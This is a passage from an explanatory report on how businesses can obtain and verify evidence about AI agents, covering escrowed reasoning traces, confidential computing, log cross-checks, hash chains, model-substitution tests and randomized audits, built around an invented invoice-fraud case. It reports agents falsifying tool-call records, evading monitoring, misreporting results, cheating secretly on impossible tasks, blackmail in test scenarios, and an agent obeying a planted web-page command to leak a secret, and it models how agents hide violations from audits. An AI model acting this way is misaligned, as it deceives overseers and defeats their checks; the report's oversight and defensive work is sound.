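American courts have an established procedure for sharing source code in patent cases. Under the model order used in northern California, the owner puts the code on a computer with no network connection in a locked room. The other side's approved experts can read it there and ask for paper copies of limited portions. A provider could show filter rules or the full text of a redacted document in the same way.

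AI companies now give assessors similar but wider access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees workspace and company equipment, and can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as the reasons for showing evidence to evaluators instead of the public.

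Having a visitor read files in a room on the provider's premises limits copying, but the provider still controls what the visitor sees. The visitor should be able to request specific files in advance and record any that the provider refuses to show.

If the records leave the building, they can also leak from the assessor. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. Other probing in May included a failed attempt to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information and calls both incidents near-misses. The precautions METR (2026) described in February include six levels of confidentiality and codenames for unreleased models. A freelance consultant hired by a wholesaler would have nothing comparable, so a secure room is probably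 the better choice for reasoning traces.

### Release after an incident, and who holds the key

Companies that depend on a small software supplier often use escrow. The supplier deposits its source code with an independent agent, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A disclosure contract can use the same arrangement for encrypted reasoning traces, with release triggered by an incident.

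Only OpenAI holds the key, which is a weakness because the company can delay a release by doing nothing. Giving the operator the key would solve this, but the operator could then read every trace, which the provider wants to prevent. Customer-held keys suit records that belong to the customer, such as stored invoices.

An escrow agent could hold a copy of the key, but a dishonest or careless agent could then open everything. Splitting the key avoids this. In Shamir's secret sharing, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 5 and the line is *y* = 5 + 3*x*. The provider receives the point (1, 8), the operator (2, 11) and the escrow agent (3, 14). Any two points fix the line and reveal the key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, so a single point reveals nothing about the key.

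If opening a trace required two of the three key shares, the operator and the escrow agent could open one without the provider, but the operator could not open one alone. The escrow agent would combine the shares and pass the text only to the agreed reader. Each run should have its own key, so that an investigation of one payment doesn't expose a year of traces. The provider would have to change how it encrypts reasoning, and no large provider is known to offer this arrangement.

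Escrow can also fail without anyone noticing. Nobody knows whether an encrypted record is complete until someone opens it, and that may first happen after a serious loss. Opening the record of a harmless run once a year would at least show that the key shares still work and that the file contains readable text.

### The reverse problem: what the provider learns

Investigations also expose the operator's secrets. If the provider's engineers examine the bad payment, they may see invoices, bank details and the names of the wholesaler's staff. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called "confine or declare". Data from a user stays confidential by default, and the system may send it to the provider or anyone else only after recording its exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log the user can read.

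Their system, CORDE, works as follows.

1. The model and the agent software run in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware shields even from the machine's owner.
2. Before sending any data, the user's software checks that the expected program is running there and which log it writes to.
3. When the agent needs to contact an outside service, the program first sends a declaration to the log, which runs in a second protected environment.
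4. The data leaves only after the log confirms that it has stored the declaration. If the log fails, nothing leaves.
5. The user can later retrieve every declaration. The log signs the number of the latest one, so a missing entry produces an error.

In a demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret to keep, then asked it for a café's opening hours. The agent obeyed a command planted in the café's web page and sent the secret to another address, but its answer to the user gave only the opening hours. CORDE didn't stop the leak, but the declaration showed the user exactly what the agent had sent. A second agent, working inside the protected environment, then traced the cause to the web page and wrote a report for the provider that left out the secret. The system also declared this report before sending it.

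Declarations increased the average time by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, over 723 test tasks that made frequent calls to outside services. All 13,402 tool requests that reached those services matched a declaration. The test is good evidence about delay, but the model completed only 13% of the tasks, with or without declarations, so it was a much weaker agent than a company would trust with payments.

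A buyer would need to understand CORDE's limits. Users have to trust the hardware makers and whoever reviewed the code. The design assumes that a provider won't do anything that leaves suspicious traces, such as declaring a message that only it can decrypt. CORDE can't control what recipients do with the data. If enough of the log's machines crash, the records may become impossible to retrieve.

The investigating agent could also be used in a way that Shiina and colleagues did not test. Inside a protected environment, it could read the *provider's* secrets, such as a reasoning trace, and give the operator only a finding. This would be quick and cheap, and no human outsider would see the trace. But the finding would be only as reliable as the model that wrote it. During the Hugging Face inquiry, an AI model that METR used to read transcripts gave a misleadingly mild account of a plainly deceptive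 act. When a finding is used to decide who pays, a person should read the relevant passages too.

### Regulators and courts

A regulator can compel a provider to disclose information that it would refuse to give a customer. Because invoices contain personal data, a data-protection authority could already demand information from the wholesaler's provider and inspect its premises. For high-risk systems, Article 74(13) of the AI Act will let market surveillance authorities see source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and other tests and documents have proved insufficient. A private contract could sensibly follow the same order, giving access to more sensitive material only after less sensitive material has proved insufficient.

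The operator can't control what a regulator investigates or when, and may never learn what it found. Asking a regulator is therefore a poor way to find out why one invoice went wrong. Regulators are better suited to faults that affect many operators or people outside the contract.

Courts can order disclosure and restrict who sees the material. In American commercial cases, a protective order often limits the most sensitive documents to outside lawyers and approved experts, so the wholesaler's own director might never read the trace that decides the case. European courts can impose similar limits when they order disclosure in product liability claims. Few companies would sue over €8,400 if they could avoid it, so the contract could instead provide for expert determination, in which a neutral specialist reads the records in confidence and gives a binding answer to a written question.

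### Can an operator rely on a reader it didn't choose?

A provider that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one. Financial auditing has the same problem and relies on legal rules about auditor independence, which AI assessment mostly lacks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few people and close social ties to Anthropic's staff, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

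For METR, money is a smaller part of this problem than access, which is harder to replace. Donations fund METR, although AI companies supply it with access and tokens, and METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it, yet an assessor that can work only while the company gives it access does depend on it in an important way.

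METR has nevertheless publicly contradicted its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version of Anthropic's report. The public version described AI's speed-up of research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A reader with private access thus showed the public that a correct sentence had left out most of the doubt. This is evidence that admitted reviewers can disagree, though a few published disagreements can't show how often reviewers have held back.

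Contract terms can reduce the auditor's dependence on the provider. Operators could choose the auditor from a trade association's list, and the auditor could serve a fixed three-year term. If the provider ended the appointment early, the auditor would be free to explain why.

The harder objection is that an operator can't check a conclusion when the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say this and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers at least know how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the redacted evidence.

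The terms of these reviews vary, and a drafter can borrow from the better ones. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions. Apollo Research, one of the assessors working with OpenAI, has stronger terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

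The secrecy matters less for a single payment because the question is narrow. For example, the reader can say whether the agent's reasoning mentioned that the account number had changed, and quote the relevant line, without revealing how the model thinks in general.

An operator that holds a proper action log doesn't have to wait for the reader before acting, so delay isn't a serious objection. Within the hour, the wholesaler can ask its bank to recall the payment and can switch off the agent's access to the register. A reasonable timetable in the contract would give the provider one working day to stop deleting records and confirm the model version and any filter events, and five working days to give the agreed reader the traces. It would allow 30 days for a written finding. To meet these deadlines, the two sides have to name the reader and sign the confidentiality agreement before anything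 goes wrong.

Small operators lack the power to negotiate these arrangements individually, but they may not need to. One attestation can serve every customer. If it cost €300,000 and the provider had 50,000 business customers, the cost would be €6 per customer. An incident reader who charged €200 an hour and took a day would cost about €1,600, which is reasonable for a loss of €8,400 but not for one of €800. The operator could pay the fee and recover it if the finding went against the provider. That would discourage idle requests, but also some honest ones. Insurers and trade associations could negotiate standard terms for their members, and public buyers could include the terms in their tenders.

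### A rule for deciding who gets what

An item that helps to answer none of the six questions can stay with the provider. For the rest, three tests settle most cases.

1. If a leak from the operator's files would give a rival or an attacker little, the operator receives the item routinely.
2. If a leak would do real harm but a short finding would meet the operator's need, an auditor or agreed reader sees the item and the operator receives the finding.
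3. If people outside the contract may suffer harm, or the provider and the operator both have a reason to keep quiet, a public authority must be able to see the item as well.

The tests sort the main items as follows.

| Item | Operator | Auditor or agreed reader | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that answered, version numbers, filter events | Always | To check the operator's copy | On lawful request |
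| Delegation messages | A readable copy | To check the copy | On lawful request |
| Reasoning traces | Summaries, and a finding after an incident | Traces of the named runs | If outsiders may suffer harm |
| Filter and routing rules | Subjects covered and possible substitute models | The full rules, in a secure room | If a fault affects many operators |
| Redacted passages | A list with reasons | The full text | The full text |
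| Test questions | Scores and a description of the test | Questions and answers | If the results are in dispute |
| Weights and training methods | No | No, but the reader may run the model on the provider's servers | Only under specific legal powers |

The second test works only if there is a reader, but a provider could agree to every entry in the middle column and never appoint one. The contract should therefore require the provider to give the operator the traces of the affected runs directly, under a confidentiality agreement, if no agreed reader has access within ten working days of an incident.

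## Check that the disclosures are complete and true

When an agent runs in the provider's cloud, most of the evidence about it comes from the provider, whose product may be at fault. Suppose the provider's log omitted the change to the packaging supplier's bank details. The wholesaler would see that €8,400 went to the account listed in its register, under a valid rule, and would have no reason to look further. The cheapest way to find such a gap is to compare the log with records that someone else wrote. Facts that only the provider recorded need more expensive checks.

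### Compare the log with records the provider did not write

The wholesaler should compare the provider's log, in both directions, with its own independent records: the log of its payment tool, the register's change history, the bank statement, and the log of the network gateway that carries its traffic. If a payment is on the bank statement but not in the provider's log, the log is incomplete. A payment in the log that never reached the bank either failed or didn't happen.

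In an invented example from Zhao, an agent's log has a valid signature and lists three external emails, but the mail gateway lists four. The fourth email may have bypassed the log, or a member of staff who shares the agent's account may have sent it. The wholesaler can avoid this ambiguity by giving the agent credentials that nobody else uses.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of comparison on five harnesses doing programming tasks. The researchers kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between harness and model, the programs each harness ran and the files it changed. They then altered copies of the harnesses' own records by removing, changing or inventing one item in each. On runs with a model they had not used before, and with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier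 set, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions the researchers had listed beforehand, so an operator should expect to spend some time adjusting its own version.

The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one at once, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of runs, this left gaps in 19 of 28 records, all of which looked complete.

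Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second one. The AI reader that best distinguished altered records from clean ones caught 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean records. A majority vote of human readers caught 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. Reading is also slow. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the METR team investigating the Hugging Face break-in had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and that OpenAI had to raise the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

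What an operator can check depends on where it keeps its own record. An operator that runs the harness can log both the model traffic and the tool calls, but if the harness runs in the provider's cloud, the operator sees only the calls that reach its tools. It needs a record of those calls in either case, because a harness can give the model the same false information that it writes in the log. Dai and colleagues simulated this by changing failed test results into passes before the model or the record received them. The ledger of model traffic therefore contained the false results too, but the separate log of programs exposed them in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. The wholesaler can use its bank statement in the same way, to catch a payment tool that reports success for a payment the bank rejected.

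Providers may also distrust the operator's records, since an operator could delete the entry that shows its own clerk approving a bad payment. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched exactly. A customer that chooses zero data retention loses this check because the provider keeps no copies.

#### How many events to check

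Software can match every entry if both records carry the call identifier. If they don't, a person has to compare entries by hand and will want to take a sample. Suppose 1% of events are missing from the provider's log. A clerk picks 300 events at random from an independent record and looks for each one in the log. The chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or about 95%.

The clerk has to pick the events from the independent record, because a sample from the provider's log cannot include events missing from that log.

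A sample of a few whole runs can easily miss omissions that occur in clusters. The agent at the larger company in the storage example does 2,000 runs a day, with 60 events in each. Suppose 20 entire runs are missing from one day's log, which is 1% of all events. If the clerk picks 300 separate events to check, the chance of noticing is about 95%. If the clerk saves time by checking five whole runs, which also contain 300 events, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

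Deliberate omissions are even harder to detect. Hiding one payment may require removing only one entry out of 120,000, and a random sample of 300 events would include that payment only 0.25% of the time. The operator should therefore check every payment and every change to the supplier register, and sample only the searches and other steps that change nothing.

### Make later changes detectable

A log is tamper-evident if people can detect later changes to it. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the hash of the entry before it. The example below uses a toy hash that a reader can check with a calculator. Each hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the payment amount and dividing by 9,973. The first entry uses zero as the previous hash.

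| Entry | Payment | Code in the original log | Code after someone changes €8,400 to €840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | €8,400 | 5,708 | 8,121 |
| 3 | €650 | 8,057 | 3,076 |

The third payment is the same in both versions, but its code has changed because it depends on the second. If the wholesaler received the code 8,057 on the day and later gets a log whose final code is 3,076, it knows that somebody altered an entry. Deleting the second payment would also change the final code, to 7,931. With the toy hash, it is easy to substitute an amount that gives the same remainder. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute entry with the same code.

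The chain protects the log only if someone other than the provider holds a copy of the latest code. Otherwise, the provider could change the second payment, recalculate everything after it and present a consistent chain. The contract should therefore require the provider to send the latest code to the operator at least once an hour, or to have an outside service timestamp it. The messages are tiny and cost almost nothing to send.

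A hash chain can show whether log entries were changed later, but not whether they were true or complete when the provider wrote them. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28. Signatures have the same limit, as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge about their own signed format. If a provider offers "tamper-proof logs", the operator therefore still has to compare them with other records.

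### Test which model answered and what the provider charged for

The wholesaler cannot confirm from its own systems which model wrote a reply, but it can test whether the replies have changed. When it approves a new version, it sends a few dozen fixed prompts, about ten times each, and saves the replies. Each month it sends the same prompts again and compares the two sets of replies with a statistical test.

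Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. Its median detection rate across a range of altered models, including quantized ones, was 77.4% with about ten replies per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services for four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, and found that 11 gave replies measurably different from those of Meta's original weights. A bug or a cost-saving setting could cause such differences, so they don't prove bad faith.

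Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can't make the same comparison, because they have no reference copy of the weights. They can only compare this month's replies with last month's, which may reveal a change but can't show which month's model is the one they paid for. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise a false alarm about once every 20 months, so customers should repeat any test that signals a change before complaining.

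*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest provider could defeat such tests. The provider could use a slightly cheaper version of the same model, substitute another model for only a small share of requests, or recognise test prompts and send them to the real model. Tests that rely on text alone were weak against these tactics. The wholesaler can make its test prompts harder to recognise by using old invoices and mixing them into the day's ordinary work, but it can't do much about the other two tactics.

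Billing for hidden reasoning raises a similar problem, because the customer pays by the token for text it cannot count. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider make a fingerprint of each hidden token and combine the fingerprints in a tree of hashes. An auditor then asks for a few fingerprints at random and checks that they belong to the tree. A second check tests whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer, since a provider could otherwise pad the count with filler. In its best result, the method detected inflated counts 94.7% of the time. It requires the provider to build the tree, and no large provider is known to do so.

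An operator that keeps the encrypted reasoning can roughly check the billed token count without help. Encrypted text is usually about as long as the original. At four characters each, 6,000 tokens take up about 24 kilobytes, so an encrypted block of 2 kilobytes would be hard to reconcile with a bill for 6,000 tokens, even if the provider had compressed the text. However, a dishonest provider could pad the block.

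Few small operators need to go further than that. Suppose each of the wholesaler's 400 monthly invoices uses 6,000 hidden tokens, at $10 per million. If the provider overcounted them by 20%, the wholesaler would pay less than $5 extra a month. The check makes more sense for an auditor who acts for thousands of customers.

### Attestation and proofs of inference

Stronger evidence of which model ran has to come from the provider's computers. The confidential-computing system CORDE relies on hardware attestation, which works in four steps.

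1. The chip maker builds a secret key into the processor.
2. When the provider loads its software and model into the protected part of the machine, the processor calculates a hash of them.
3. The processor signs the hash with a key that the maker has certified.
4. The operator, or an auditor, checks the signature and compares the hash with the one on file for the approved version.

The provider reveals only a hash, so it keeps its weights secret. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model, and almost none for the largest models. Redesigning a service that spreads each model over many machines is probably a greater burden than the slowdown.

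A matching hash shows that the same files ran on Monday and Tuesday. It doesn't show that they were the files the provider tested and documented, so an auditor has to check that link once. The signature is also only as reliable as the hardware. In October 2025, TEE.fail described an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys from Intel and AMD processors and forge attestations. The attack needs physical access to the machine, which the provider's data centre always has and outsiders rarely do. Attestation is therefore better protection against a careless provider or a dishonest employee than against a provider determined to cheat.

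Standards for presenting this evidence are still at an early stage. Kainan and Hershman describe TRACE v0.2, a draft that combines in one record the model's identity, a measurement of the running software, the policy in force and a hash of the tool transcript. An auditor could use this record to confirm that the model named in the log made the calls.

Cryptographic proofs of inference let an organisation check which model produced a reply without trusting the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each reply, it can then produce a proof that the committed model generated that reply from that input. Producing these proofs is slow. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof itself was smaller than 200 kilobytes.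 At that speed, proving a run with 30 calls to the model would take more than seven hours. Newer methods are probably faster, but the leading models are also much larger.

A provider could reduce the computation needed by proving only a sample of its replies. It would commit to its weights in advance, and the auditor would choose 300 replies after the provider had sent them. If the provider had used another model for 1% of replies, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one proof would fail. This is a reasonable aim for a future contract, but today an operator would be wiser to use its bargaining power to get the model's name in every response.

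Neither attestation nor a proof would show that the action log is complete. A provider could prove that the right model wrote every reply and still lose the log entry for the supplier's bank details.

### Keep the record out of the agent's reach

The agent may also interfere with the record. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article for METR, Rein (2026) argues that the tools that record and display an agent's activity are security-critical infrastructure. He would treat everything an agent produces, including its reasoning, as untrusted input, much as a company treats an attachment from a stranger. He acknowledges that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence, but he argues for preparing for agents that are better at hiding it.

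Some agents have already tried to falsify records of their actions. Kainan and Hershman report that investigators of the Hugging Face incident found false records of tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which tested whether coding agents would cheat, notes that some agents in an incident involving outside infrastructure tried to change local logs, even though those logs were not the authoritative record. In the paper's own experiment, the software kept its record of all actions outside the environment the agents could reach.

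In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, written for the research group Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents severely evaded monitoring in around 2% of sessions and seriously misrepresented what they had achieved in around 2%. Some falsely reported that a review agent had approved their work. Coding sessions may not resemble invoice processing, but the wholesaler still has good reason to record approvals in the system the clerk uses, where the agent can't write them.

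The wholesaler can apply Rein's argument with familiar controls. A separate program should write the log under an account the agent can't use, to storage that allows new entries but no changes or deletions during the retention period. If logging stops, the payment tool should stop too. A command planted in an invoice will also appear in the log, where it could mislead an AI model used to review it.

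### Audits of an agent that can hide its acts

Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* to study when random audits would keep such an agent honest. In their model, the agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and decides how much effort to spend on hiding the unauthorised one. The company that trains the agent commits to choosing its checks at random and sets the size of the penalty. The agent knows the odds and the penalty, and does whatever gives it the higher expected score.

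An invented example shows how their main result arises. Some agents gain 3 points from an unauthorised action and others gain 10, while an honest action gains nothing. An audit detects an open violation 90% of the time. An agent can hide the violation, which loses it 2 points but reduces the detection rate to 30%. An agent that is caught loses 100 points. If *p* is the probability of an audit, the expected score for an agent with 10 points to gain is 10 − 90*p* from an open violation and 8 − 30*p* from a hidden one.

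| Probability of an audit | Agent that would gain 3 | Agent that would gain 10 | Chance of catching the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 1.8% |
| 5% | Obeys | Violates and hides it | 1.5% |
| 27% | Obeys | Obeys | No violation to catch |

Raising the probability of an audit from 2% to 5% deters the first agent but leads the second to conceal its act, which makes the second agent less likely to be caught despite the more frequent audits. An operator that finds fewer violations after increasing its audits could therefore overestimate how much its agents have improved.

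A larger penalty allows fewer audits. With a penalty of 1,000 points, auditing just under 3% of actions would deter both agents. But if the second agent could erase all the evidence for 2 points, it would always expect to gain 8, so no penalty or audit rate would deter it. Gans and Holden prove that rare audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't find out in advance what will be audited, and the penalty can be larger than the loss of the task's reward.

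The wholesaler can't control the last of these conditions, because it doesn't train the model. It can meet the first by keeping the log out of the agent's reach. To meet the second, it should pick the sample after the month has ended, when no agent can adapt to the choice. Severe but rare audits are the most vulnerable to an agent that looks for the schedule, because an agent that knows when they will happen can avoid nearly all the risk.

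These results are theoretical, and actual models may not calculate in this way, but Gans and Holden find a similar pattern in the Hugging Face incident. Many agents that already had the answers they needed kept attacking other systems. They expected a check on how they had obtained the answers and were trying to defeat it, but OpenAI's grader made no such check.

Experiments give mixed results on how much the threat of an audit deters a model. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* put three leading models in a scenario known to provoke blackmail and stated the probability of an audit in their instructions. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as that probability rose. In the coding tests of *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, however, a threat of review deterred only one of the models in the pre-registered experiment, whereas one sentence stating the rule stopped every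 model from cheating. The wholesaler had no rule about changes to bank details, so writing one is an obvious and free improvement.

Tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly need particular care. Gans and Holden show that if stopping earns nothing and the worst penalty is losing the task's reward, an unauthorised attempt with no other downside is never worse for the agent than stopping. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation of training in which 30% of tasks had no honest solution. Once the trainer penalised cheating, the agent worked honestly on the tasks it could solve and cheated in secret on the others. When the reward for reporting that a task was impossible was high enough, honest reports prevailed instead. The simulation used one learning method and assumed that the agent knew which tasks were impossible.

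Paying an invoice whose account number the agent can't confirm is a task of this kind. The wholesaler can't change how the provider trained the model, but it can ask whether training rewarded stopping. It can also tell the agent that passing such an invoice to a clerk counts as finishing the job, and avoid judging the agent by the share of invoices it pays without help.

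## Assemble the minimum set and test it on an incident

The table below gathers the records and documents discussed so far into a list short enough to attach to a contract. No standards body, regulator or trade association has adopted this list. Others have already asked for most of the items separately, so the last column names the closest rule or proposal.

One useful precedent is *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of a contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies. The draft would have required a summary of an agent's intermediate steps and a record of which model answered and why. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "Auditability Card" of six questions for the makers of agents, including what happens when logs go missing.

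| Item | What it helps establish | Who receives it | Cost to the provider's secrecy | Closest rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action log with parameters, results and errors | What the agent did, and who was affected | Operator | Low | AI Act, Article 12, for high-risk systems; OpenTelemetry, with parameters optional |
| Approval record for the exact parameters | On whose authority | Operator, which usually writes it | None | OWASP, for security-critical actions; Zhao |
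| Readable delegation messages | On what instructions | Operator | Low to medium | No rule; Nian and colleagues ask for the chain of responsibility |
| Name and version of the model that answered | With which model | Operator | Low | OpenTelemetry; GSA's March draft |
| Harness version and a hash of the base instructions | On what instructions, and with which software | Operator | Very low | Kainan and Hershman, for the harness; an earlier OWASP draft, for the prompt version |
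| Filter events | Within which limits | Operator | Low | An earlier OWASP draft |
| Documents on uses, permissions, failures and tests | Within which limits | Operator | Low | Annex XII and US memorandum M-26-04, in part |
| Change notices, with time to test | With which model, and within which limits | Operator | Low | GSA's March draft |
| Latest code from the log's hash chain | Whether anyone altered the log | Operator | None | Nian and colleagues ask what protects the record |
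| Help after an incident | All six questions | Operator | Low | GSA's March draft: notice within 72 hours, logs kept for 90 days |
| Reasoning traces of named runs | Why the agent acted, as far as it wrote this down | Agreed reader; the operator gets a finding | High in bulk, low for one run | No rule; GSA's March draft asks for summaries |

The list leaves out model weights, training methods and a standing feed of reasoning.

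### The payment incident

The test case is an invented incident involving the wholesaler's accounts-payable agent. Real attackers have already tricked agents into paying them. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes two campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, that used instructions hidden on websites. In the test case, the fraudster has simply broken into the packaging supplier's mailbox and changed the account number on a genuine invoice.

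| Time (UTC) | Event | Record that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | The provider announces that from 3 November its base instructions will tell agents to settle routine discrepancies without asking. Nobody at the wholesaler tests this. | Change notice |
| 3 November, 06:00 | The new instructions take effect. | A new hash, 7c3a, in the day's first run |
| 09:01 | Invoice 88120 arrives from the supplier's real address. | Mail log and invoice archive |
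| 09:02 | Run AP-0217 starts on Model A and matches the invoice to a purchase order. | Action log |
| 09:06 | The account number is new, so the agent tells a subagent: "Check that the account number on invoice 88120 is valid." | Delegation message |
| 09:11 | The subagent checks the number's format and reports that the change looks genuine. | The subagent's tool calls and result |
| 09:14 | The agent changes the supplier's account in the register. | Action log; the approval record shows no approval and no rule |
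| 09:15 | The agent orders a payment of €8,400, and the bank accepts. | Action log and bank statement |

The supplier asks about its money at 10:00 on 3 December. By 10:30 a clerk has asked the bank to recall the payment, though after a month the money has probably gone. She has also switched off the agent's access to the register and told the provider to stop deleting records. By 11:00 she has followed the payment's call identifier to the register change and found that no rule covered it. By noon she has read the delegation message and listed the three other changes of bank details since 3 November, which the suppliers confirm by phone. That afternoon the finance director finds the provider's notice in a shared mailbox.

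The next working day, the provider confirms that Model A answered and that no filter fired. Within five working days, the agreed reader receives the reasoning trace. In it, the agent wrote that the new account was in another country and treated this as routine. The reader then runs the invoice 20 times under each set of base instructions. The agent stops to ask a person in 17 runs under the old instructions and 4 under the new ones, a gap that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

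The new instructions therefore made the payment much more likely. But the wholesaler would probably bear most of the loss, because the provider had announced the instructions and the wholesaler had let its agent edit the register without a rule for doing so.

### Removing one item at a time

Nian and colleagues show with a short formal argument that a single missing field can make a whole class of questions unanswerable. Suppose a rule can be checked only with a certain set of fields. If one of those fields is missing from every log entry that could have held it, compliance with the rule is undecidable, however many other events the log contains.

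The wholesaler bears the loss at first, because it normally still owes its supplier €8,400. It might argue that the supplier should have protected its mailbox, or that the bank failed to check the payee's name against the account. It needs evidence to pass any of the loss to the provider.

| Item removed | What nobody can now establish | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation message | Whether the main agent asked for the wrong check or the subagent did the right one badly | The wholesaler. If it had bought the subagent from another company, it could not show that company was at fault, and the company could not clear itself. |
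| Model version | Whether the approved model answered, and whether it would do the same again | The wholesaler, even if the provider had switched models in breach of contract |
| Approval record | Whether anybody permitted the change of account | The wholesaler. A clerk may get the blame, and an insurer that requires human approval may refuse to pay. |
| Change notice | What changed on 3 November, and whether the provider had warned anyone | In dispute if the contract required a notice; otherwise the wholesaler |
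| Reasoning trace | Whether the agent noticed that the account was abroad | The wholesaler, as before |

The approval record also needs a check that the log is complete for the period. In Zhao's worked example, a missing approval proves a violation only if the log is complete. If the wholesaler's approval system had been down that morning, finding no approval would prove nothing about the clerk, although losing the log would itself be a failure.

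### What is indispensable

The wholesaler needs the delegation message, the model version, the approval record and the action log that connects them. If any of these four is missing, it can't answer all six of its questions from the other items in the table.

Recovering the information afterwards is a poor alternative. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides statistical signals in agents' text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote what. It attributed 82–87% of the text correctly in ordinary tests, but this fell to 22–24% when the researchers removed every agent's identifier. The method also can't show whether anyone approved an action. Recording events as they happen adds little delay. The group's own tool, which checks and logs each tool call before it runs, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

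The change notice belongs in the minimum set because it largely determines who pays, and because it was the wholesaler's only chance to catch the problem in advance. It isn't needed to reconstruct the payment, since an investigator could learn from the hashes that the instructions had changed and ask the provider for the old text.

The reasoning trace was useful but did not change the remedy or the loss. The 40 test runs were better evidence of the cause than the agent's own account, and they depended on the version records. However, one invented case can show that an item is needed but can't justify dropping another. If the agent had been working with the fraudster's instructions in mind and hiding it, the trace might have been the only clue. The trace therefore stays in the set, under restricted access.

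### One floor for all agents, or tiers by risk

A single minimum set for all agents is simple and covers those whose importance nobody foresaw. Sorting agents by type of use, as the EU does, leaves the wholesaler's agent outside the strict rules even though it moves money. Sorting can also exclude agents altogether. Hsu and colleagues point out that US bank regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk management excludes generative and agentic AI.

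The case for tiers is that they avoid unnecessary costs. An agent that only drafts market summaries doesn't need an agreed incident reader, and a small company that had to appoint one might give up on the agent or ignore the rule.

The best compromise is to require the items that take little effort, which are the action log, approvals, delegation messages and version fields, for every agent that can change anything outside its own workspace. An operator may never read some of these records, but it can't create them later if it turns out to need them. The items that take more work, such as fresh tests, an agreed reader and outside audits, should depend on the worst result the agent could cause by combining its tools. By that measure, access to the supplier register counts as access to money.

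### Contract, standard or statute

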